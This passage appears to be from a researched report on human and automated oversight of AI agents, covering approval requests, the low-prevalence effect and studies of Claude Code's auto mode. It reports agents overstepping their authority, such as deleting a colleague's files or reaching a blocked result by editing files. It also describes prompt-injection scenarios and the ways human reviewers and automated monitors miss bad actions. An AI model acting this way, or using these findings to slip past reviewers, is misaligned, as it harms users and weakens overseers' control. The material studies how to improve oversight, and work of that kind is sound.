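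Mackworth's volunteers worked without automation, which gives people a further reason to stop looking because it handles most problems itself. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this with a simple flight simulation in which participants had to catch the engine faults that an automated system missed. When participants also had to steer and manage fuel by hand, those whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system varied between good and bad. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

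So people can supervise a reliable system well if they do nothing else, and OpenAI's Watch Mode tries to create that situation. But a user who does other work while an agent handles their email correctly for months is in much the same position as the participants who missed the failures of the constant-reliability automation.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review of the research, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also described automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's bad advice or fail to act because the aid didn't alert them. Training and instructions don't prevent this either. A detector that refers possible leaks back to an agent's user could have this effect if the user assumes that messages it doesn't flag are safe.

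### When bad events are rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in a series of images and varied how many of the images contained one. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

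Wolfe helped to test the effect on radiologists at a Boston hospital. Over nine months, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 scans in one sitting, they missed 12%, as WBUR (2011) reported. Wolfe warned against treating the 30% as a measure of the radiologists' usual performance. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because people may concentrate harder in a test session than on an ordinary working day.

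Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied how well people find targets that are much rarer than others in the same task, using data from a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Part of that gap may reflect unfamiliarity, since a player may not recognize an item they have never seen. Similarly, an agent's user who has learned to spot an odd payment could easily miss an odd forwarding rule in their mailbox because they have never seen one.

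Of these experiments, the one in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) is closest to the mail example. Participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, some of which contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages (3, 15 or 60 per person). Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed. Each participant at that rate received only three attacks, too few to measure individual performance reliably, so the evidence comes from the group as a whole.

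Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for the implication that as software blocks more attacks, people become more likely to miss those that remain. They also consider how someone could exploit this effect by deliberately creating the conditions in which a human operator fails. A patient attacker might do better by planting one email than by planting fifty.

### How a sensible person can miss most attacks

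A person may miss most attacks without being careless. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between how well people can tell bad events from harmless ones and how readily they object.

In a simple model, every action an agent proposes looks suspicious to some degree. Harmless actions average 0 on a scale of suspicion and bad ones average 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Some harmless actions therefore look more suspicious than some bad ones. The user picks a threshold and objects to every action above it.

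The hit rate is the share of bad actions the user objects to, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the user objects to. Lowering the threshold raises both. Sensitivity, written d′, is the number of standard deviations between the two averages, which is 2 here. Only greater sensitivity lets a user catch more bad actions without stopping more harmless ones.

The threshold that minimizes the expected cost of mistakes is:

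best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

Here p is the share of actions that are bad, and ln is the natural logarithm. If both errors are equally serious and 1% of actions are bad, harmless actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the best threshold is 1 + 4.6/2, or 3.3. Bad actions score 2 on average, and only about 10% of them score above 3.3.

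The table shows what the best threshold does for 1,000 actions in three situations.

| Share of actions that are bad | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | Hit rate | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | The same | 1.2 | 79% | 85 of 400 | 69 of 600 |
| 1% | The same | 3.3 | 10% | 9 of 10 | Fewer than 1 of 990 |
| 1% | 50 times as high | 1.3 | 74% | About 3 of 10 | 89 of 990 |

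The user's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. If bad actions became rare and the user kept the threshold at 1.2, they would catch about eight of the ten bad actions but also stop about 113 harmless ones. If both errors are equally harmful, letting nine bad actions through is the better choice.

In the table, when the share of bad actions falls from 40% to 1%, the share of them that the user misses rises from 21% to 90%, which is the prevalence paradox. But the number missed falls from 85 to 9, so blocking attacks before they reach the user is still well worth doing.

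A missed attack on a mailbox can expose bank statements, while a false alarm wastes a minute, so it is a poor assumption that the two are equally harmful. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the user should object far more readily, which brings the hit rate back to 74%. About 12 of every 13 objections will then be false alarms. A user who sees this may decide that they are worrying too much and object less readily, although the false alarms are part of the best strategy.

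Choosing the threshold also requires knowing how common attacks are. In an earlier example, an attack cost $5,000 and the user's time was worth $20 an hour. If a false alarm wastes one minute, a miss costs 15,000 times as much. If 1 in 1,000 actions is bad, the best threshold catches 99% of bad actions but also questions 64% of the harmless ones. If only 1 in 100,000 is bad, the best threshold catches 52% and questions fewer than 3% of the harmless ones. Months without a visible problem encourage users to believe in the lower risk. A user who believes this but faces the higher risk will miss about half the attacks instead of 1%.

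### Whether rarity changes the threshold or the ability

The worked example shows how a sensible person could behave, and experiments can test whether people do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 on a scale where researchers usually call 0.8 large. Their ability to tell targets from other items changed by an average of 0.13, which could be chance.

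Professional searchers shifted their thresholds about as much as novices did. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest effects, which often means that unimpressive results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons also lacked usable data.

Threshold shifts may not account for every miss. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often the minds of 60 people wandered while they searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Someone whose mind has wandered hasn't really chosen a high threshold, but both kinds of miss lower the hit rate, so a low hit rate alone can't show which one is responsible.

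Breaks and shorter sessions might help a user whose mind wanders, but they won't do much for one who has correctly concluded that objecting is rarely worthwhile. Some people also miss rare targets because they answer too fast, and they catch their mistake if they get a chance to correct it. A short delay before an agent sends an approved email could give users that chance.

With phishing emails, low sensitivity is a problem even when attacks are common. *Gone Phishin'* (Kasprzak, 2016) describes a Carnegie Mellon study in which participants read about phishing and then judged 38 emails, half of which were phishing. On average, they correctly identified just over half of the phishing emails. Casey Canfield, one of the researchers, suspected that some anti-phishing training mostly makes people more cautious and doesn't always improve their ability to tell phishing from genuine mail. In the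 terms of the worked example, such training would lower the threshold, so people would catch more attacks but also reject more genuine mail.

Clearer requests could improve sensitivity instead. In the second row of the table, raising d′ from 2 to 3 would lift the best hit rate from 10% to 49%, while stopping only about one harmless action in 1,000. Stating in the request that the user has never written to the address before might have this kind of effect, though somebody would have to measure it.

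### Warnings that people stop seeing

All of this assumes that the user looks at the request, which habituation can prevent. People respond less and less to a signal that they see repeatedly without consequence. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report scanning people's brains as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped dramatically the second time people saw a warning, then fell further with later exposures. In a longer experiment by some of the same researchers, attention declined over a five-day working week but recovered at least partly between days.

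A weaker brain response doesn't prove that people make worse decisions. Temple University (2017) noted in a summary of this work that habituation isn't necessarily bad, since a brain that gave everything its full attention would waste effort. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) is more relevant to agents because it describes a field experiment that measured behavior. Participants saw privacy warnings when they installed apps on their own phones, and their adherence to the warnings fell substantially over three weeks.

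Some participants instead saw polymorphic warnings, which look different each time they appear. These participants' adherence fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reported a 20% improvement in attention and adherence.

An agent could vary its approval requests in the same way, but the benefit would depend on what the user can learn from them. A new color may get someone to read a request to send an email to an unfamiliar address, but it won't help them determine whether the address belongs to their accountant. Varied requests would also draw attention to every harmless action, and an annoyed user might switch to "always allow".

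### Permissions on phones

Connecting an agent to an account is much like accepting the permission list that Android phones once displayed before installing an app. Users had to accept the whole list or cancel the installation. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others choose and install apps on their own phones. The researchers recruited the second group without mentioning security, so that participants would behave normally.

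In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the observed group, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked. Another ten knew the permissions list existed but didn't look at it, and three of them said they used to read it but had stopped. The remaining ten were unaware of the list, although it had been on the screen every time they installed an app. About 90% of apps displayed permission warnings, so a warning did little to distinguish a dangerous app from an ordinary one.

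Reading the list often didn't help either. Only 3% of survey respondents answered three questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. About half of the answers were at least partly right. When asked in person, participants could explain an average of 39% of the permissions of an app they already used.

In the interviews, Felt and colleagues asked participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge, and only 9 of 25 answered correctly. Four participants had an app that could, and three of them said it couldn't. One of these three had just heard the researchers explain the permission and had repeated the explanation correctly. Another knew that her app sent messages but assumed it would always ask her first. More than a decade later, some users of the OpenClaw agent also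 assumed that it would always ask before acting.

Other participants thought their apps could do more than they could, often because a heading such as "Phone calls" sounded broad. Felt and colleagues argue that this also weakens the warnings, because someone who believes every app gets dangerous powers has little reason to read each list. They recommend hiding permissions that carry no clear risk and describing what could go wrong instead of naming the resource an app would use.

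The phone's designers showed the whole list of permissions at installation because they feared that frequent requests would teach people to click "OK" without reading. Most users dismissed the single list too. The list also appeared before users knew which feature needed which permission. Someone who approves a mailbox connection weeks before an agent uses it has the same problem.

Phone users could get warnings from more knowledgeable users, a protection that agent users may lack. Five of the 25 participants understood permissions reasonably well and sometimes read them, and Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could warn others in reviews, which 22 of the 25 read. A reviewer can warn others about an app that requests too many permissions, but an attack hidden in one person's email is much harder to warn others about, because it may never reach another user and even its victim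 may not know about it.

### What has improved detection

Many attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including forcing people to wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't examined. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the prevalence effect. Adding a second searcher has produced mixed results.

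In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the financial rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when rewards and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. An agent's user already has a financial reason to care about a rare attack, so this finding isn't very encouraging.

A more promising method is to plant extra targets so that they are less rare. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained a T. Some students also got 50 extra displays mixed in, all containing a T, and were shown where it was after each answer. Others got a block of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the real targets, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier test of a similar method did increase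 false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, so the improvement may come with more false alarms in other tasks.

Airports already do something similar, using software that projects pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of real luggage and then tells the screener that the threat was fake. An agent's maker could likewise occasionally send users a fake request that imitates one from a hijacked agent. However, when Becker and colleagues' participants looked for two different letters, the planted targets mainly helped them find the letter that had been planted. Practice with fake bank transfers might therefore do little to help users notice a malicious calendar invitation. Also, at the rate used in the first experiment, one request in six would be fake, which paying customers probably wouldn't tolerate.

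In another experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, changing the question removed the prevalence effect completely. Participants picked the item that most resembled a target, rather than deciding whether a target was present, and their pick was often the real target. This method would be useless in an airport line, because screeners would pick something from every bag. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned. The method might suit an agent's record better than a baggage line. Asking the user to pick the day's least expected action and open its details would produce only one false alarm a day.

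### From the laboratory to an agent

Laboratory tasks may overstate how much the rarity of failures affects an agent's user. Many experiments tell people after every answer whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifted people's threshold for reporting a target much more with this feedback than without it. When targets are rare, nearly all of the feedback confirms that nothing was there. Without feedback, some people start to suspect that they are missing targets and report them more often. In one recent pair of experiments, rarity increased the share of targets people missed when they got feedback, but had no reliable effect when they got none.

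An agent's users may see the flight booked or get an accurate inbox summary even after a silent compromise. This appears to confirm that approving the request was right, and may make them even less inclined to object. Laboratory participants who get feedback at least learn when they have missed a target. Nobody tells an agent's users whether an approval was correct, which would suggest a smaller effect if they didn't also get this apparent confirmation.

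Other differences between users and laboratory participants could make users better or worse at noticing attacks. Participants may judge hundreds of nearly identical images in a session, while a consumer might see five approval requests in a day and have less time to get tired or bored. Users also know things that participants don't, such as who their accountant is. But participants usually know exactly what they are looking for, whereas most users have no clear idea of what an attack looks like. Attacks on agents may also be much rarer than the targets in these experiments. Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analyzed had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few had them in less than 1%.

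The type of supervision also matters. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tests, in which the signal appears only briefly, from searches of an image that stays visible until the person moves on. Reviewing an approval request is like searching an image, because the request waits for an answer. Watching an agent click through websites is closer to a vigilance test such as Mackworth's, because a user who looks away may miss the step that mattered.

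In nearly all of these experiments, the target was on the screen for anyone who looked carefully enough, but an agent's bad action may not be visible to the user. Suppose the user in the last row of the table catches 74% of bad actions, but half of all bad actions produce requests that look exactly like harmless ones, perhaps because the request names a file and leaves out the address. The user will object to those 9% of the time, the same rate as for harmless actions, and the overall hit rate will fall to 42%. If the agent carries out that half without showing any request, the rate will fall to 37%.

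## Approval requests: usage records and controlled studies

These laboratory findings can be compared with everyday use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked most users to approve each command that could change something. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* from March 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic's figures from August. When the agent presented a whole plan instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans.

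Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a request, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

### What a 97% approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high means that many users click by reflex. It may be right, but the rate alone is weak evidence. If 1 request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Boredom can't explain that rate, because the reviewer is software. To judge the human rate,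 one would need to know how many requests deserved refusal and whether the 3% that users refused were among them.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. Users probably read plans more carefully, but they can also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, while they have little to disagree with in a command that lists the files in a folder.

Anthropic reports that 5% of standing rules allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command that runs a program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so in practice the second kind of rule permits nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI, who should understand the risk better than most. People write standing rules to save effort, but they may write such broad ones because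 they don't realize how much the rules cover or because they find narrower rules too tedious to set up.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 users, suggests that people grant broad permissions partly because of the choices they are offered. Thirteen participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests, and three said they read requests carefully. When participants had an easy way to limit a permission, for example to one folder or to one company's email addresses, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary choices.

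### Habit or a sensible saving of effort

People may approve requests without taking them in because of habituation, or because they have sensibly decided that reading isn't worth the time. Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a day on 250 working days a year, reading each one properly takes ten seconds longer than approving it unread, and the developer's time is worth $60 an hour. Reading them all would take about 69 extra hours a year, worth about $4,200. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, the developer would get an average of 2.5 dangerous ones a year. Careful reading that raised the share caught by 50 percentage points would pay for itself only if each prevented accident would have cost more than about $3,300.

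Deleting a test folder would cost less than that, while deleting a customer database would cost far more. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, the break-even cost falls to about $330. Developers don't know which rate they face, so either choice could be reasonable.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence that experienced users still oversee their agents even when they approve fewer actions. It compares Claude Code users by experience, using sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced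 users watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving every step.

If people had merely stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer, so the result counts against the simplest version of habituation. But Anthropic points to other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product also requires approval until the user changes the setting, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting they wanted all along. And users who have switched off approval requests can object only by interrupting.

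Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Only the second category might include some overreach, meaning actions outside what the user asked for. A user who steps in because the agent has misunderstood the task is paying attention to the work, but may not spot a command that quietly copies a password file. Software developers can also test what an agent produces, and Anthropic suggests that the shift toward monitoring may be slower in fields where results are harder to check.

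Approval records can't show which reading is right. Salerno and colleagues reached a similar view from interviews with practitioners. They warn companies not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as proof that users want the same decision made for them in future. A better test is to send people a request they plainly ought to refuse.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic reported such a test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even when a tester approved the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's automated check.

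The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked it 89% of the time. Anthropic also reports how the two sets of answers overlapped, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Here, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also harder for people to catch. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have raised detection from 89.0% with auto mode alone to only 89.6%.

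Detection also fell as the number of requests grew. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier requests. Habituation could explain the drop, but testers may also have reasonably concluded after 50 harmless requests that the next one was probably harmless too. The comparison is also between different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

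The study gives good reason to doubt that people who approve nearly everything are filtering out the clearly dangerous requests. It is less certain how far the 13.6% applies to real work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who could lose a company database. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they failed to recognize danger or recognized it and were reluctant to object.

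Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced that auto mode would become the default. In the same announcement, it said that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Willison, a software developer who has warned about prompt injection for years, found it easy to believe that auto mode works better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

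### Letting software answer instead

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, and that later versions extended it to every plan. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. As a result, how well the software checks approval requests is beginning to matter more for many users than how carefully they read the requests themselves.

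According to Anthropic's March description, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A separate language model reviews all other actions in two stages. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first one blocked. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Instructions planted in an email therefore can't influence the reviewer directly, and an agent misled by them can't justify its actions to the reviewer. But without that material, the reviewer sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as the number of a job the agent wants to cancel.

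When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

In March the complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample left out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, asking the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

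Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, and that it was arguably a step backward for someone who read every request. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review changes to important live systems themselves.

Two independent tests used requests that left the agent's authority unclear and found much higher miss rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. Several months later, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) ran the same tasks on Qwen Code and newer versions of Claude Code and Codex.

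| Who ran the test | What the automated check had to stop | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Trębacz and colleagues (Codex) | Invented cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August | The dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues | Overreach after unclear requests | 81% |
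| Yang and colleagues (Claude Code) | Overreach after unclear requests | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues (Codex) | Overreach after unclear requests | 93% |

Part of the 81% comes from file edits that auto mode doesn't review. Agents that couldn't find the expected command often got the same result by editing a file. Ji and colleagues put the miss rate at 70.3% for actions that reached the reviewer. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different kind of task and don't treat the two figures as contradictory.

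Yang and colleagues found that the rates were so high because the checks had no access to most of the rules that were broken. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments, and the agent proposed to delete a colleague's files as well. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't include that limit. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted limits, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. The checks blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, and switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help.

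Stating the limits helped. When the researchers added a sentence saying whose files the agent could delete, and in which project, Claude Code's check missed 8% of the same forbidden actions, down from 67% in a repeat of the original test. It also blocked fewer permitted actions. Codex's check still missed 20% to 26%, partly because it sometimes classified an action as unauthorized but approved it anyway as low-risk. When the agents redid the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. A precise request therefore worked better than any review of a vague one, but the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, which an ordinary user doesn't have. No attacker caused any of the overreach in these tasks.

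Neither test included human participants. Users might do well on them because they know whose files they meant, even if that isn't written down. The software lacks some of what users know, but it reads every request, which users may not do.

Evidence from real sessions tentatively favors auto mode. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a language model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who stay with manual approval may be doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, a smaller share of the flagged sessions would involve serious harm, even if serious harm were just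 as common across all auto mode sessions as across all manual ones.

Companies can also cut the number of requests by confining an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. Anthropic found that this removed 84% of permission requests in its internal use. Trębacz and colleagues use an example of 10,000 actions by Codex to illustrate how a sandbox and an automated reviewer work together. Of these actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer alternative to four of the refused actions and stops to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. A study of non-programmers provides some evidence on whether people make good decisions about the few requests that remain.

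### Supervising a simulated day

For Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through one simulated day. It handled email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. No attacker was involved. Each participant saw the actions in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved, and worked with one of three designs:

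- With per-action approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, a language model let eight actions through and sent the other ten to the participant.
- With their own rules, they chose in advance whether the agent could spend money, send or publish things, delete things and read private information. For each category the choices were "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never".

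| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests each person answered | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Share of those requests that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach denied when the agent asked | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action. The gap with automated review was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also added later recruits to the rules group, which weakens the random assignment, but the gaps were slightly larger among participants recruited before then.

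The rules failed mostly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most overreach triggered an approval request, and they approved two-thirds of those requests. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

Caution about blocking useful actions can't fully explain why participants chose "ask". No assigned task required private information, so a "never" rule for that category would not have interfered with any task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Their choice is understandable, because they were writing a general rule without knowing what would come up that day. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions of a kind they had said, before the task, the agent should *never* take.

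It is unclear why people with their own rules approved more requests. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the worst requests, as the students in Brandimarte and colleagues' experiments disclosed more when they felt in control. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group that blocked the least. Or the more cautious people may have chosen "never", so their refusals don't appear among the answered requests. That could explain part of the low 33%, but not the 40%, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

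In automated review, the model sent participants all seven overreach actions but only three of the 11 necessary ones. Blocking those ten actions outright would have stopped all of the overreach, along with three necessary actions. Instead, participants approved 46% of the overreach, so the 54% in the table mostly reflects their decisions. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, normally blocks a flagged action without asking the user.

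Most users who were asked approved one overreach action, a call to the airport to confirm their flight. With per-action approval, 88% allowed it, compared with 21% to 35% for the other six actions. All 31 people who were asked because of rules they had set also allowed it. The call costs nothing and sounds like part of getting somebody to the airport. An attacker who could choose what a hijacked agent asks for would want a request like this.

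### Why people caught more in one study than in the other

People asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Bad actions were more common in Yan's study, where they made up seven of the 18, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Yan also described every action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers judged commands.

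The prevalence effect alone could produce a gap this large. The people with per-action approval denied about 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the necessary ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 in the signal detection model. If people with the same sensitivity faced one bad request in 50, considered both kinds of mistake equally serious, and adjusted their threshold perfectly, they would catch only about 10% of the bad requests.

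However, the comparisons within Yan's study don't follow this pattern. Overreach made up 70% of the requests that people answered under automated review and 39% under per-action approval, yet people denied a slightly smaller share of it under automated review. That difference in denials could easily be chance. Overreach was also so common in both groups that neither had much reason to expect harmless requests, so the study can't show what happens when overreach is rare.

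The wording of requests matters too. Most agents show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even a user who reads the line carefully may approve the command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

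*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of information while keeping the share of bad requests fixed. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look right, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

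Each of the 80 volunteers saw one of four designs and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
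| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Better information more than halved approvals of unsafe requests. Approvals of harmless requests fell by only about six percentage points, so people weren't simply refusing everything. By the same calculation as before, sensitivity rose from about 1.3 in the first row to 1.8 in the last. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from arranging them better could be due to chance. The study was small and exploratory, and its unpaid volunteers had nothing at stake.

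Even with the best of these designs, people missed about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe, and they took twice as long per decision as with the simplest design. At that pace, a developer with 100 requests a day would spend almost an hour on them. More detailed requests are therefore practical only if there are few of them, which is an argument for letting a sandbox and an automated reviewer handle the rest.

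The share of unsafe requests that people refused rose by 31 points from the first row to the last. Information of this kind might therefore account for much of the 46-point gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers, and perhaps all of it if people learn even less from a raw command than from a short description.

Other differences between the two studies could also have raised the rate of blocked overreach in Yan's. Yan's participants only had to supervise, while the testers also had coding work to do. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants whether an agent should be able to buy things or read messages without being asked, which may have made them watch for those actions. The studies also measured slightly different things. Yan's study counts turning down $12 travel insurance as blocked overreach, even if the participant just didn't want insurance and never noticed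 that the agent had gone beyond its task.

Neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so neither shows which matters most. An experiment could do this by showing people the same bad actions either as raw commands or in plain language, and making those actions either rare or common. Testing plain language with rare bad actions would be especially useful, because owners of a Muse or a Dot probably face that combination. A request to buy a lounge pass is easy to understand, but it may arrive after months in which every request was fine.

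## Experiments in which users work with a misled or compromised agent

Participants in those studies saw a request they could refuse. Many attacks involve no such request, and the user sees only the finished work, such as a ranking of job candidates or a price comparison. Several experiments have tested whether people notice when such work is wrong.

### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 303 participants recruited online. Most were university graduates who used AI often. Each person spent about 40 minutes on three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate from a set of résumés or answering mail in a working email program. The researchers presented the tasks as ordinary work and didn't say that they were testing security.

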